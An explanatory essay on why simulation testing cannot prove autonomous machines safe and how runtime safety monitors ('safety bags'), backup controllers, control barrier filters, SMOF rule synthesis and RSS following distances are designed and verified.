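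A clean record in simulation is evidence only about the conditions the simulator includes. Suppose the floor is wet on 1% of deliveries and the vehicle fails on 5% of those, but the simulator contains only dry floors. After a million clean runs, the zero-failure rule puts the failure rate below 3 in a million. The real rate is at least 5 in 10,000, more than 150 times as high. Another million clean runs would push the bound further below the real rate.

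Profiles also differ between sites. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. A vehicle tested for a warehouse with wide aisles and trained staff may do much worse in a shop. The profile can also change at a single site, for instance when workers get used to the vehicle and start walking closer to it.

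### Situations nobody has seen

Engineers can't list the situations they have never encountered, but they can estimate how often such situations will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of types of situation seen exactly once by the total number of observations. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the basic idea.

Suppose observers watch 1,000 real deliveries and sort them by type of situation. If 40 types appear exactly once, the chance that the next delivery is of a new type is about 40/1,000, or 4%. This is because each of those 40 deliveries would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999, while none of the remaining 960 would have been.

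This gives a rough estimate of how much the simulator leaves out. Suppose the engineers build a simulator that covers every type in the log, and the vehicle passes a million runs. Its failure rate in familiar situations is probably below 3 in a million. But about 4% of real deliveries will involve something new, and if the vehicle fails on 1 in 100 of those, its overall failure rate is about 4 in 10,000. Further simulated runs are then nearly useless, and the engineers would learn more by watching more deliveries. To bring the estimated share of new situations down to one in a million, they would need to log at least a million deliveries.

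The estimate depends on what the observers record and how finely they divide deliveries into types. If they don't record the state of the floor, they will class a delivery over a wet floor as "ordinary" and never count it as new. If the types are so narrow that every delivery is unique, the estimate is 100%, while with only two types it will soon be zero. The deliveries should also be independent, and a thousand from one dry week are not a fair sample of the year. The estimate also doesn't indicate which new situations are dangerous.

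IEC 61508 gives a more optimistic calculation for a program with a known number of properties, each equally likely to come up in a test run. With 4,000 properties and 75,000 runs, the chance that at least one property never came up is about 3 in 100,000. Real situations don't meet these conditions, because their number is unknown and some are far more common than others.

### The heavy tail

How much testing can achieve depends on whether the remaining danger comes from a few fairly common situations or many rare ones. Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated the difference with two imaginary cars (2018). Each car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, so it meets about 1,000 in a billion miles of testing. The last row below applies the Good–Turing estimate to the expected counts.

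| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during the test | Practically all, about ten times each | 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Very long, if the repairs work | 1.01 million miles |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | Almost zero | 99% |

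The second car's developers fix about 1,000 problems and improve the car by 1%. If they drove another billion miles, they could gain about 1% more. Statisticians call this distribution of surprises heavy-tailed, because the rare kinds together account for much of the total. The two cars' accident figures look the same before the repairs, but the developers can tell the cars apart by counting the kinds of surprise that have come up only once. They have to keep logging each situation after fixing it, or they won't recognise a repeat.

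Nobody knows exactly what the distribution for road traffic looks like, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. Software faults provide some indirect evidence. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. In another example they give, a command and control system under test, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults appear early, and each later repair improves reliability less.

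The example is harsher than reality in assuming that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. If each also removed 49 related kinds, with no overlap, half of the 100,000 would disappear and the distance between surprises would double. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of the argument, accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but objects to relying on a cycle of driving, failing and fixing. Koopman's later article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, puts more hope in remote assistance, where a person helps the car with a situation it can't handle. This avoids the need to foresee every situation, although the car still has to notice in time that it needs help.

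### The only practicable check

Defenders of simulation can accept most of this and reply that there is no better alternative. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate an autonomous system as a whole. Traditional engineering relies on models, and a driverless car's environment is too complex to model fully. There are no rigorous techniques for validating systems that learn to drive end to end.

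The claim is hard to dispute for the period before release. Proofs can establish useful properties of a component, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the real ones. Road tests with a safety driver check the whole system in the real world, but as the mileage figures show, they can't cover enough miles to support strong conclusions about deaths.

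Even if a clean simulation record is the best evidence of safety available, it may be too weak for a regulator to accept as proof. Sifakis and Harel don't claim otherwise, and they call for more powerful testing theory and clear criteria of success. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation certification for requiring a very low failure probability, conceding that nobody could demonstrate it, and accepting a weaker method instead. They thought it more honest to leave a system out of service, or to set a less demanding target at first and let society decide openly whether to accept the risk.

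Kalra and Paddock likewise recommend pilot projects and rules that change as evidence comes in. The formula t₀ / (t₀ + t) indicates roughly how slowly such a project would have to grow. If a fleet has run for t₀ hours without a serious failure, and its operator wants a 90% chance that the next stage will also be free of one, that stage can last only a ninth as long. Simulation can justify a faster start only to the extent that people already have reason to trust the simulator.

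Sifakis and Harel also describe a trend towards runtime assurance, the wider family of designs that includes safety bags. In conventional risk analysis, engineers must identify the causes of danger and build in countermeasures at the design stage. Sifakis and Harel consider this unrealistic for such complex environments.

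## How a safety bag is built

IEC 61508 defines the safety bag in clause C.3.4 of its Part 7. In the 2000 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduced, a safety bag is an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification from the main computer's. Its only purpose is to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". It monitors the main computer continuously and prevents the system from entering an unsafe state. If the main computer starts to enter a potentially hazardous state, either the safety bag or the main computer has to bring the system back to a safe one.

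A safety bag on the warehouse vehicle would therefore let it deliver a load to the wrong bay, as long as it didn't endanger anyone on the way.

A safety bag has its own specification, whereas in diverse programming engineers build several versions from one specification and compare the results. According to the standard, diverse programming does not prevent errors in interpreting the specification. It also can't correct a false assumption in the specification, such as that the floor is dry, because every version shares it. Under the standard, a safety bag is meant to protect against faults in the specification as well as in the code. It protects against a false assumption only if the people who write the monitor's rules don't make the same one.

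The 2010 edition calls the technique a "diverse monitor" and divides it into two forms. The monitor can run on a separate computer, or on the same computer as the function it watches if engineers can show that the two are independent. The 2000 definition of a safety bag excluded monitors that run on the main computer. An assessors' guide from The 61508 Association (2023) includes the shared form among its architecture techniques. Risknowlogy's *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a training company's guide, suggests the shared form where a second computer is impractical and describes a separate computer as stronger protection.

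### Elektra

The best-known early safety bag is in Elektra, an Austrian railway interlocking. An interlocking controls signals and points (the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another) so that trains cannot receive conflicting routes. Alcatel Austria began developing Elektra in 1985 and put the first system into operation in 1989 (Kantz and Koza, 1995, *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*).

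Elektra has two channels with different software. Suppose a signaller requests a route from platform 3 to the main line. The first channel works out which points have to move and which signal should turn green, and issues the commands. The second channel checks those commands against safety rules. One rule might be that a signal can turn green only if all the points on the route are locked and no train is on it. A command takes effect only if both channels agree, so if they disagree, the signal stays red and the train waits.

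The rules were an early use of artificial intelligence. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a prototype of the safety module with about 100 to 200 rules, written in a language for expert systems, which apply if-then rules to a set of facts. A railway engineer can read each rule without understanding how the first channel plans a route.

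Elektra's two channels protect against design faults. Its hardware is also triplicated so that the railway keeps running when a unit fails, and the failed unit can rejoin without a shutdown. About 15 Elektra interlockings were in operation by 1995. In January 2002, Alcatel delivered one for a marshalling yard at Wels with 188 sets of points, according to Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002). Thales' *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90*, a later product page, gives Elektra a safety integrity level (SIL) of 4, the highest of the levels that set how dependable a safety function must be.

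### Rejecting commands

The request checker in the LAAS robot architecture, R2C, applies the same idea to a machine that makes its own plans. Some descriptions expand the name as "Requests and Replies Checker" and others as "Request and Resource Checker". The architecture has three levels. The top level contains a planner and an executive, which carries out the plan. The bottom level contains modules that each do one job, such as taking pictures or moving the robot. The executive sends requests to the modules, and each module reports back when it finishes or stops early.

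The checker sits between these levels. It receives the executive's requests, the requests modules send one another, and the modules' reports. It uses these to track which activities are running and which resources they are using. For a planetary rover, the developers might set a condition that the rover must not drive while its antenna is transmitting.

A compiler turns these conditions into a structure similar to a binary decision diagram, a branching chart of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the antenna transmitting?" In a standard diagram, each question is evaluated at most once per check, so developers can calculate the longest time a check will take. This limit matters for a moving robot because a late rejection may be useless. *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots* (Py and Ingrand, 2004) describes how this kind of real-time control fits into a robot's software.

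The checker is less independent than Elektra's second channel because it relies on reports from the modules it controls. If the movement module reports that the rover has stopped when it is still rolling, the checker may approve a request that it should reject.

Engineers who use a rejecting filter have to trust its rules, its information about the system's state, and whatever happens after a rejection. Rejecting a request to start driving leaves a robot standing still, which is usually harmless, but a car on a motorway needs a substitute action when its command is rejected. The main controller keeps control throughout, and the filter checks its next command as a new request. However, if the planner keeps sending the same unsafe request, the robot will get stuck.

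A filter can also predict several steps ahead. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested such a filter in a simple driving simulator with a deliberately faulty planner, which skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted the journey's fuel budget. The filter predicts the results of each command and substitutes cautious driving in the current lane if it predicts a collision risk or a failed mission. Tsai and Hariri ran each design 108 times.

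| Design | Missions completed | Restricted-area violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0.31 |
| Switch to a backup controller, checking driving safety only | 44% | 0.31 |
| Filter that checks driving safety and the mission | 73% | 0.15 |

The design that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults, as one would expect from the standard's definition. A restricted area may be dangerous, for example because people are working there, but a monitor will keep the car out only if it has a rule about the area. Even the filter that had such a rule only halved the number of violations.

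### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture combines a capable but untrusted main controller, a simple, trusted backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent harm. Suppose the warehouse vehicle is travelling at 2 metres per second towards a stationary worker, and the backup can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The vehicle needs one metre to stop. If it must stay half a metre from the worker, the monitor has to switch before the distance falls to 1.5 metres, and slightly earlier to allow for its own delay.

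For a more complicated machine, engineers calculate a region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup controller can return it to a stable state. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) did this for a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright. The main controller was a small neural network, and the backup multiplied the errors in two angles and two speeds by fixed numbers.

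The researchers combined the same four quantities into an instability index, xᵀPx, where x lists the quantities and P is a matrix calculated in advance. The index is 0 when the pendulum is upright and at rest. According to their model, the backup can still recover the pendulum while the index is below 1. The monitor checked the index every 2 milliseconds and switched to the backup if the index reached 1 or the network's output was late. It returned control to the network only when the index had fallen below 0.1. With a single threshold, the two controllers might have alternated rapidly.

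In a demonstration, someone pushed the pendulum, the network began to lose control of it, and the backup recovered it. A full guarantee would have required the monitor to predict the next state, because one bad command could move the pendulum from inside the region to an unrecoverable state. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time, arguing that their estimate of the region was cautious and that the problem had never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled the region's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no unrecoverable states, but they acknowledge that sampling can't rule them out.

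Their second machine was a wheeled rover that followed a corridor. Its monitor used laser measurements to define three zones. The monitor limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle was in the outer zone and to 1 metre per second when one was in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, the rover stopped, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond laser scan.

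The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. This result is somewhat less reassuring because the protection at the sides depended partly on a speed limit in the controller that the monitor was supposed to guard against. The researchers had made the side zones small to avoid needless stops in a two-metre-wide corridor, partly because the network could not request more than 1 metre per second, a limit that the attack removed.

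In the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, the main controller is usually a human pilot. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16 fighters in 2014 because pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns or fail to notice they are flying towards the ground. The system repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. When that path would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It returns control once the aircraft is clear.

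The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) was designed first to do no harm, second not to impede the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. It therefore waits until almost the last moment to intervene, and the pilot can override it. This reduces unwanted interventions but leaves little room for errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s. In one 2016 case, a student pilot had passed out and the aircraft was in a steep dive. When the pilot is conscious, it is harder to be sure that the aircraft would have crashed without the system.

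ASTM International published a standard for this kind of design, F3269, in 2017. The standard first covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. The design combines an untrusted "complex function" with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. An input manager checks and prepares the monitor's data. A drone might have one recovery function that flies it home and another that lands it immediately if it cannot safely reach home.

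### Altering commands

A third design changes an unsafe command as little as possible. Engineers define a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive in every safe state, and require that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. This limits how quickly h may fall, and the limit tightens to zero at the edge of the safe region. At each time step, the filter chooses the command closest to the main controller's that satisfies this condition. Engineers call h a control barrier function.

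For the warehouse vehicle and the stationary worker, h could be the distance between them minus 0.5 metres. With α equal to 1 per second, the vehicle's speed towards the worker in metres per second may not exceed h. Suppose the planner keeps requesting 2 metres per second:

| Distance to worker | Highest permitted speed | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
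| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

The vehicle slows down smoothly, and the filter does not change commands that steer it away from the worker. The main controller's commands pass unchanged whenever they satisfy the condition, so there is no separate handover. But the calculation assumes that the vehicle can follow the permitted speed. When it begins to slow, 2.5 metres from the worker, it has to brake at 2 metres per second squared. If a wet floor allows only half of that, the vehicle will exceed the permitted speed and may come within half a metre of the worker.

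Engineers therefore have to trust both a model of how the machine responds and the program that calculates the altered command. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the difficulties. For some machines, the calculation is a standard problem that a computer can solve quickly, but for others it is hard to guarantee an answer in time. Constraints may conflict and leave no permitted command. Near the edge of the safe region, the filter may also switch on and off rapidly, which wears out motors.

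Some designs blend the commands of the main and backup controllers, giving the backup more weight as danger increases. This avoids abrupt changes, but the blend may be worse than either command. If the main controller steers left around a pillar and the backup steers right, an equal blend steers straight into it.

| Design | What engineers must trust, besides the monitor and its sensor data | How the main controller regains control |
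|---|---|---|
| Reject the command | The result of doing nothing, or a substitute action | It never loses control, and its next command may pass |
| Switch to a backup controller | The backup, the switch and the estimated region from which the backup can recover | The monitor switches back after a set margin, or a person approves it |
| Alter the command | A model of the machine and a calculation that finishes on time | Commands pass unchanged as soon as they are safe |

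A monitor may combine these designs. The rover's monitor altered speed commands in its two outer zones and took over completely in the inner one.

### Keeping the monitor independent

A safety bag is useful only if the fault that makes the main controller dangerous doesn't also disable the monitor. Anything the two share can cause a common failure:

| Shared part | Example of a common failure | Possible remedy |
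|---|---|---|
| Processor | A crash stops both programs | A separate processor |
| Software | Both call a library routine that contains a bug | Different code, programming language and compiler |
| Specification | Both assume a dry floor | Rules that a separate team derives from hazards |
| Sensors | Dirt covers the only laser scanner | A second sensor, preferably of another type |
| Clock | A slow clock makes late commands appear punctual | A separate timer |
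| Power | One blown fuse disables the controller, the monitor and the brakes | A separate supply, or brakes that engage when power fails |

Running the checker on a second processor and giving it different code each protect against only certain faults. According to the catalogue of designs in *SafeDSE* (2026), a checker on a second processor survives random hardware faults in the first, and a checker with different code does not repeat the main program's design faults. A checker moved to another computer can still contain a mistaken assumption about the floor, and rewriting its code does not help if the only processor fails.

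The rover's monitor was partly independent of its network. Nesti and colleagues put both on one chip to save space and power. A hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, gave each its own processor cores, memory and ports. The monitor's virtual machine had no internet connection, and it controlled the motors, so the network could not bypass it. But engineers had to trust the hypervisor, and a chip failure would have stopped both the network and the monitor. Both virtual machines ran versions of Linux, whereas the pendulum's monitor and network ran on different operating systems. The rover's network and monitor also got their distance readings from the same laser scanner, so both could miss the same obstacle.

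Factories face similar trade-offs. Their older safety systems were usually physically separate from the control system. A presentation by the 61508 Association (2023) describes products that put ordinary control and safety functions in the same controller. These products have separate inputs and outputs for control and safety, and some also have separate communications and separate processors of different types.

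A later railway platform from Thales can run an application and a deliberately different version of it on a single computer. Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer say this achieves the same level of safety as their designs with two or three computers. The platform also continuously tests its processor, memory, buses, clocks and disks. Such tests matter for any backup or monitor that rarely acts, because a fault in it could otherwise go unnoticed until it is needed.

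The monitor also has to fail safely. Risknowlogy recommends a watchdog, a timer that forces the system into a safe state unless it receives a signal at the right moments. Only the monitor should be able to send that signal, so the machine stops if the monitor crashes. This suits a pump or a warehouse vehicle, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, so it needs a recovery function that still works after part of the system has failed.

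### Keeping the monitor simple

According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), engineers must show that a learned component and its monitor are sufficiently independent, which includes analysing how one failure could affect both or spread from one to the other. They can then treat the learned component as unrelated to safety, and the monitor takes on the safety integrity level that the learned component would otherwise have needed.

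A safety bag moves the burden of proof from the main controller to the monitor, which is worthwhile only if the monitor is much easier to verify. A monitor whose decision depends on ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible inputs. A computer can check all of them, but it can't check every possible input to a neural network that receives camera images. If engineers keep adding rules until the monitor can judge every manoeuvre, they will have built a second planner and will have to verify that instead.

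A simpler monitor is usually less permissive, meaning it restricts the main controller more. A simple estimate of the region in which the backup can recover must leave out some recoverable states, so the monitor sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues tried to avoid this by using several backup controllers and calculating the safe regions for different conditions in advance. During operation, the monitor selects the region that fits the current conditions. In tests with a path-following robot, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control period. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, but their monitor needs more analysis before use than one with a single region.

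Even a short monitor can contain mistakes. Risknowlogy's guide includes a few dozen lines of sample code for a pump that doses chemicals. The controller proposes a flow rate, and the monitor opens a gate if the message is intact, the rate is below a maximum and has not risen too quickly, and the measured flow is consistent with the proposed rate. The last check switches the pump off if the controller requests flow but the sensor detects none. A pump that is off has no flow, so this monitor would never let it start.

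That mistake is safe but makes the pump useless. Another mistake is dangerous because, once the gate is open, the controller sends the flow rate directly to the pump, and nothing in the code ensures that this is the rate the monitor checked. A faulty controller could send the monitor a permitted rate and then send the pump one five times as high. A reviewer can find both mistakes by reading a page of code, but would be much less likely to find them in the 151,000 lines that steer the weeding robot Oz.

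## Writing the monitor's rules

The sample monitor for the dosing pump would have prevented the pump from ever starting, because the person who wrote its rules overlooked an ordinary situation. A mobile robot needs more rules than a pump, and they can interfere with one another. LAAS-CNRS, the Toulouse laboratory that recommended safety bags in 2005, has developed the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), a method for deriving such rules from a hazard analysis and checking them by computer. Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) describe it in full in *SMOF*. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, applied it to a new robot and examined the cases in which it produced no usable rules.

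### From hazards to invariants

Masson's robot, which the French company Sterela was developing, checks the lamps along airport runways at night. Its four-wheel-drive platform holds a light sensor out to one side, 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps, and moves at up to 1.4 metres per second. An operator at the end of the runway supervises the robot on a tablet and can't see it directly.

The hazard analysis starts from diagrams that break each mission into messages and conditions. Engineers combine each message or condition with guide words such as "no", "later" and "other than", and ask what would happen. For example, combining "load the map" with "other than" gives the case where the operator loads the wrong map and the robot plans a route through a prohibited area.

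Sterela's diagrams contained 47 messages and 24 conditions, which produced 1,623 possible deviations. The analysts interpreted 226 of them, found that 97 could do some harm, and condensed these into ten hazards. Operating rules deal with five. For instance, the control tower has to confirm that the runway is closed to aircraft. The robot's mechanical structure deals with a sixth, debris falling on the runway, which leaves four for the monitor.

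Engineers then turn each remaining hazard into a safety invariant, a condition that must always hold and that the monitor can check from its own observations. The airport robot has four:

- It must not exceed a maximum speed.
- It must not move while its communication link is down.
- It must not enter a prohibited zone.
- It must not collide with an obstacle.

The invariant about communication came from a different concern, that the robot might block the runway when an aircraft had to make an emergency landing. The first idea was for the robot to drive itself away, but the engineers would then have had to certify its navigation, battery, sensors and motors, and they couldn't even measure the battery's charge precisely. They decided the operator should fetch the robot instead, which is possible only if the operator knows where it is.

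No tool performs this step. Masson writes that it has no defined method and depends on the user's expertise, so the computer checks that follow can only be as good as the invariants people supply.

### Warning states and interventions

SMOF models each invariant separately and divides every observed quantity into a few classes. For the speed limit, the classes are "below the margin", "within the margin" and "at or above the maximum". The model also contains physical constraints. For example, speed can't go from the lowest class to the highest without passing through the margin.

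In the model, a state that violates the invariant is catastrophic and irreversible. A warning state is one from which the system could reach a catastrophic state in one step. In the speed model, the robot is in a warning state when its speed is within the margin. The monitor intervenes only in warning states, and its interventions must remove every step that leads to a catastrophic state.

Engineers describe each intervention by its effect and the conditions under which it works. Braking stops the speed from rising to the next class, but it is reliable only if the speed has just entered the margin. If the robot has been accelerating within the margin for a while, it may be too close to the maximum for the brakes to act in time. Similarly, locking an arm in its folded position works only if the arm is already folded.

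### Searching for a rule set

For example, a factory robot from the German company Kuka has an arm on a mobile platform and carries boxes in a space it shares with workers. One of its invariants is that the arm must not extend beyond the platform when the platform is at or above a certain speed. The monitor can brake the platform or lock the arm in its folded position. The model has six states, and the table shows the rules SMOF found for them.

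| Platform speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below the margin | Safe | Safe |
| Within the margin | Warning: lock the arm | Warning: brake |
| At or above the limit | Warning: lock the arm | Catastrophic |

The middle state in the left column is a warning state because the platform could speed up and the arm extend in the same step. Locking the arm there also ensures that the braking rule always engages the brakes in time, because the arm can then be extended while the speed is within the margin only if it was already coming out when the speed entered the margin.

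In each warning state, the monitor can do nothing, brake, lock the arm, or both brake and lock the arm, so three warning states give 4³ = 64 candidate rule sets. SMOF arranges the candidates as a tree and searches it by branch and bound. It assigns interventions to one warning state at a time, tests the results with the model checker NuSMV, and saves time by abandoning branches that can't succeed. Interventions only remove steps from the model, so if a partial rule set blocks something the robot needs, adding more interventions can't unblock it.

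NuSMV checks two requirements, here in the notation of temporal logic:

- Safety: AG ¬cata. On every path, at every moment, the system is not in a catastrophic state.
- Permissiveness: AG EF s, for every non-catastrophic state s. Wherever the system is, some path still leads to s.

Without the second requirement, a monitor that always kept the brakes on would be a valid solution. If the Kuka robot's monitor can only brake, a safe rule set exists, but it brakes whenever the speed enters the margin, so the platform can never drive fast, even with its arm folded. SMOF rejects this rule set. It finds the one in the table only if the monitor can also lock the arm.

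Lists of such rules are easy to get wrong when written by hand. Masson, Machin and colleagues' *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (2016), which presents the same example, swaps the two interventions. Its rules lock the arm when it is already extended and brake when it is folded, which would let the platform accelerate with the arm extended. This is probably just a copying error, and NuSMV would reject those rules immediately.

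### When the search finds nothing

The hazard analysis for the Kuka robot produced 13 invariants, of which the monitor could handle seven. The engineers eventually had rules for all four of the airport robot's invariants. With the original requirements, however, the search failed for two of each robot's invariants.

| Invariant | Why the search failed | What the engineers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Airport robot: stay out of prohibited zones | After stopping near a zone, the robot can't drive away again | They accepted that a person must move it |
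| Airport robot: avoid collisions | Stopping near every obstacle prevents the robot from measuring lamps | They added a sensor and an intervention |
| Kuka robot: no extended arm at speed | Braking alone rules out fast driving | They added the arm lock |
| Kuka robot: don't tilt a box it is holding | It could grip a box while its gripper was already tilted | They added a gripper lock, or allowed tilting in the storage area |

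In the last case no safe rule set existed at all. In the other three, safe rules existed but restricted the robot too much.

For the prohibited zones, Masson replaced the default requirement with a weaker one, EF s, which only requires each state to be reachable from the start of the mission. The monitor may then stop the robot permanently. This makes a solution possible again, but it weakens the requirement for every state, and in a large model it is hard to tell which abilities the robot has lost. A later version of SMOF lets engineers specify which states the robot's tasks require. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* describes this as very useful in practice, because the default is so strict that it often makes the search fail.

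Collisions were the hardest case. The airport robot has to pass its light sensor over lamps but must keep away from people, and its two original laser scanners couldn't distinguish lamps from people. The engineers added a third scanner at the height of the light sensor. If the two lower scanners detect an obstacle and the third does not, the obstacle is low enough for the light sensor to pass over it. The engineers also added an intervention that lets the monitor prevent the robot from turning towards the lamps.

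Masson first modelled a single obstacle as a point. This model had 16 warning states, and the search found a good rule set, which was to stop when a tall obstacle is close and to restrict turning when a low one is beside the platform. Real obstacles have a size, and there may be several, so a more realistic model divided the robot's surroundings into five zones. It had 94 warning states and, with two interventions, up to 4⁹⁴ (about 4 × 10⁵⁶) candidate rule sets. The thorough search did not finish in a reasonable time. A faster version, which can overlook solutions, ended after four minutes without finding any.

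Masson then wrote out the rules from the simple model by hand, and NuSMV confirmed that they were safe and permissive in the realistic model. The model checker could do this even though the search for rules had failed, because checking a rule set is much easier than finding one.

Engineers must also check that rules for different invariants don't conflict. A car might have one rule to brake when it gets too close to the car ahead and another to accelerate when another car approaches from behind, and heavy traffic would trigger both. SMOF merges the separate models, looks for states in which the monitor would order incompatible interventions, and checks permissiveness again. The airport robot's four rule sets passed these checks.

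### Calculating the threshold

The SMOF models represent the margin only as a class of values, so engineers have to work out its size from the machine's worst-case response time.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle is travelling at 2 metres per second towards a stationary worker. The monitor and the brakes together take 0.3 seconds to respond, after which the vehicle slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. At speed v, with response time t and braking rate b, the stopping distance is

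vt + v²/2b = 0.6 + 1.33 = 1.93 metres

If the monitor triggers the brakes at 2.5 metres, the vehicle stops more than half a metre from the worker.

On a wet floor, the brakes might achieve only 0.75 metres per second squared. Stopping then takes 0.6 + 2.67 = 3.27 metres. The monitor still acts at 2.5 metres, of which 1.9 remain when the brakes take hold, so the vehicle hits the worker at

√(2² − 2 × 0.75 × 1.9) ≈ 1.07 metres per second

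The monitor worked as designed. Its sensors measured the distance correctly and it sent its command on time, but its threshold was right only for a dry floor.

The engineers could raise the threshold to 3.8 metres, which would also keep the vehicle half a metre from the worker on a wet floor. But in a busy warehouse, the vehicle would then brake for many people it could have passed safely. The engineers could instead limit the vehicle to 1.5 metres per second whenever the floor might be wet. It would then stop in 1.95 metres, so the old threshold would be enough, but someone or something would have to report that the floor might be wet.

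The calculation also assumes that the worker stands still. Someone walking towards the vehicle at 5 kilometres per hour covers another 2.27 metres before it stops, even on a dry floor, which increases the required distance to 4.2 metres. Sterela used this walking speed for the airport robot because an operating rule keeps other vehicles off the runway during the robot's missions. The monitor's threshold therefore depends on people obeying that rule.

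### A safe following distance

Cars need a more general formula, because the obstacle ahead is usually moving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed one as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for careful driving. The rules are meant to ensure that the car doesn't cause a collision, and that nobody collides if every driver follows them. They can't guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from driving into it.

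The formula covers the worst case for a car following another. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at the lowest rate it can be sure of. The minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is its guaranteed braking rate and B is the front car's maximum braking rate. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the car in front is stationary and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the formula reduces to the warehouse vehicle's stopping distance.

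When the gap falls below d, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". The car may still accelerate during the response time, but it must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. The cars begin at a safe distance, and they can't collide without the gap first becoming unsafe. When the gap becomes unsafe, d leaves just enough room for the proper response, so the episode ends with a safe gap or a standstill. The same argument applies to the next episode.

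A car can apply the rule separately to every vehicle around it and then obey the lowest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. These limits can't conflict because none of them requires a car to speed up. If the rules also required a car to accelerate when another approached quickly from behind, a car between two others might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

Choosing the numbers is the hard part. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated the safe distance between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. The values below assume that the front car can brake at up to 0.7 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

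| Braking the rear car can be sure of | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 26.9 m |
| 0.5 g | 38.8 m |
| 0.4 g | 56.6 m |
| 0.3 g | 86.4 m |
| 0.1 g | 324.5 m |
| 0.05 g | 681.7 m |

The bottom row is for a car on ice following one on a good surface. A car that always kept this distance would be safer but almost useless in ordinary traffic. If it always kept 27 metres, it would be relying on good grip. Worn brakes, a downhill slope and a bend all reduce braking, and the front car may stop faster than expected, for instance by hitting a fallen boulder.

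Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as "flat, dry road" and "hill with possible ice". Within each region, engineers can prove that a particular distance is safe. The car could still select the wrong region. To make this less likely, it can use indirect evidence, for example by assuming patches of ice when the temperature is near freezing and it has recently rained. It might also brake lightly occasionally to check its grip.

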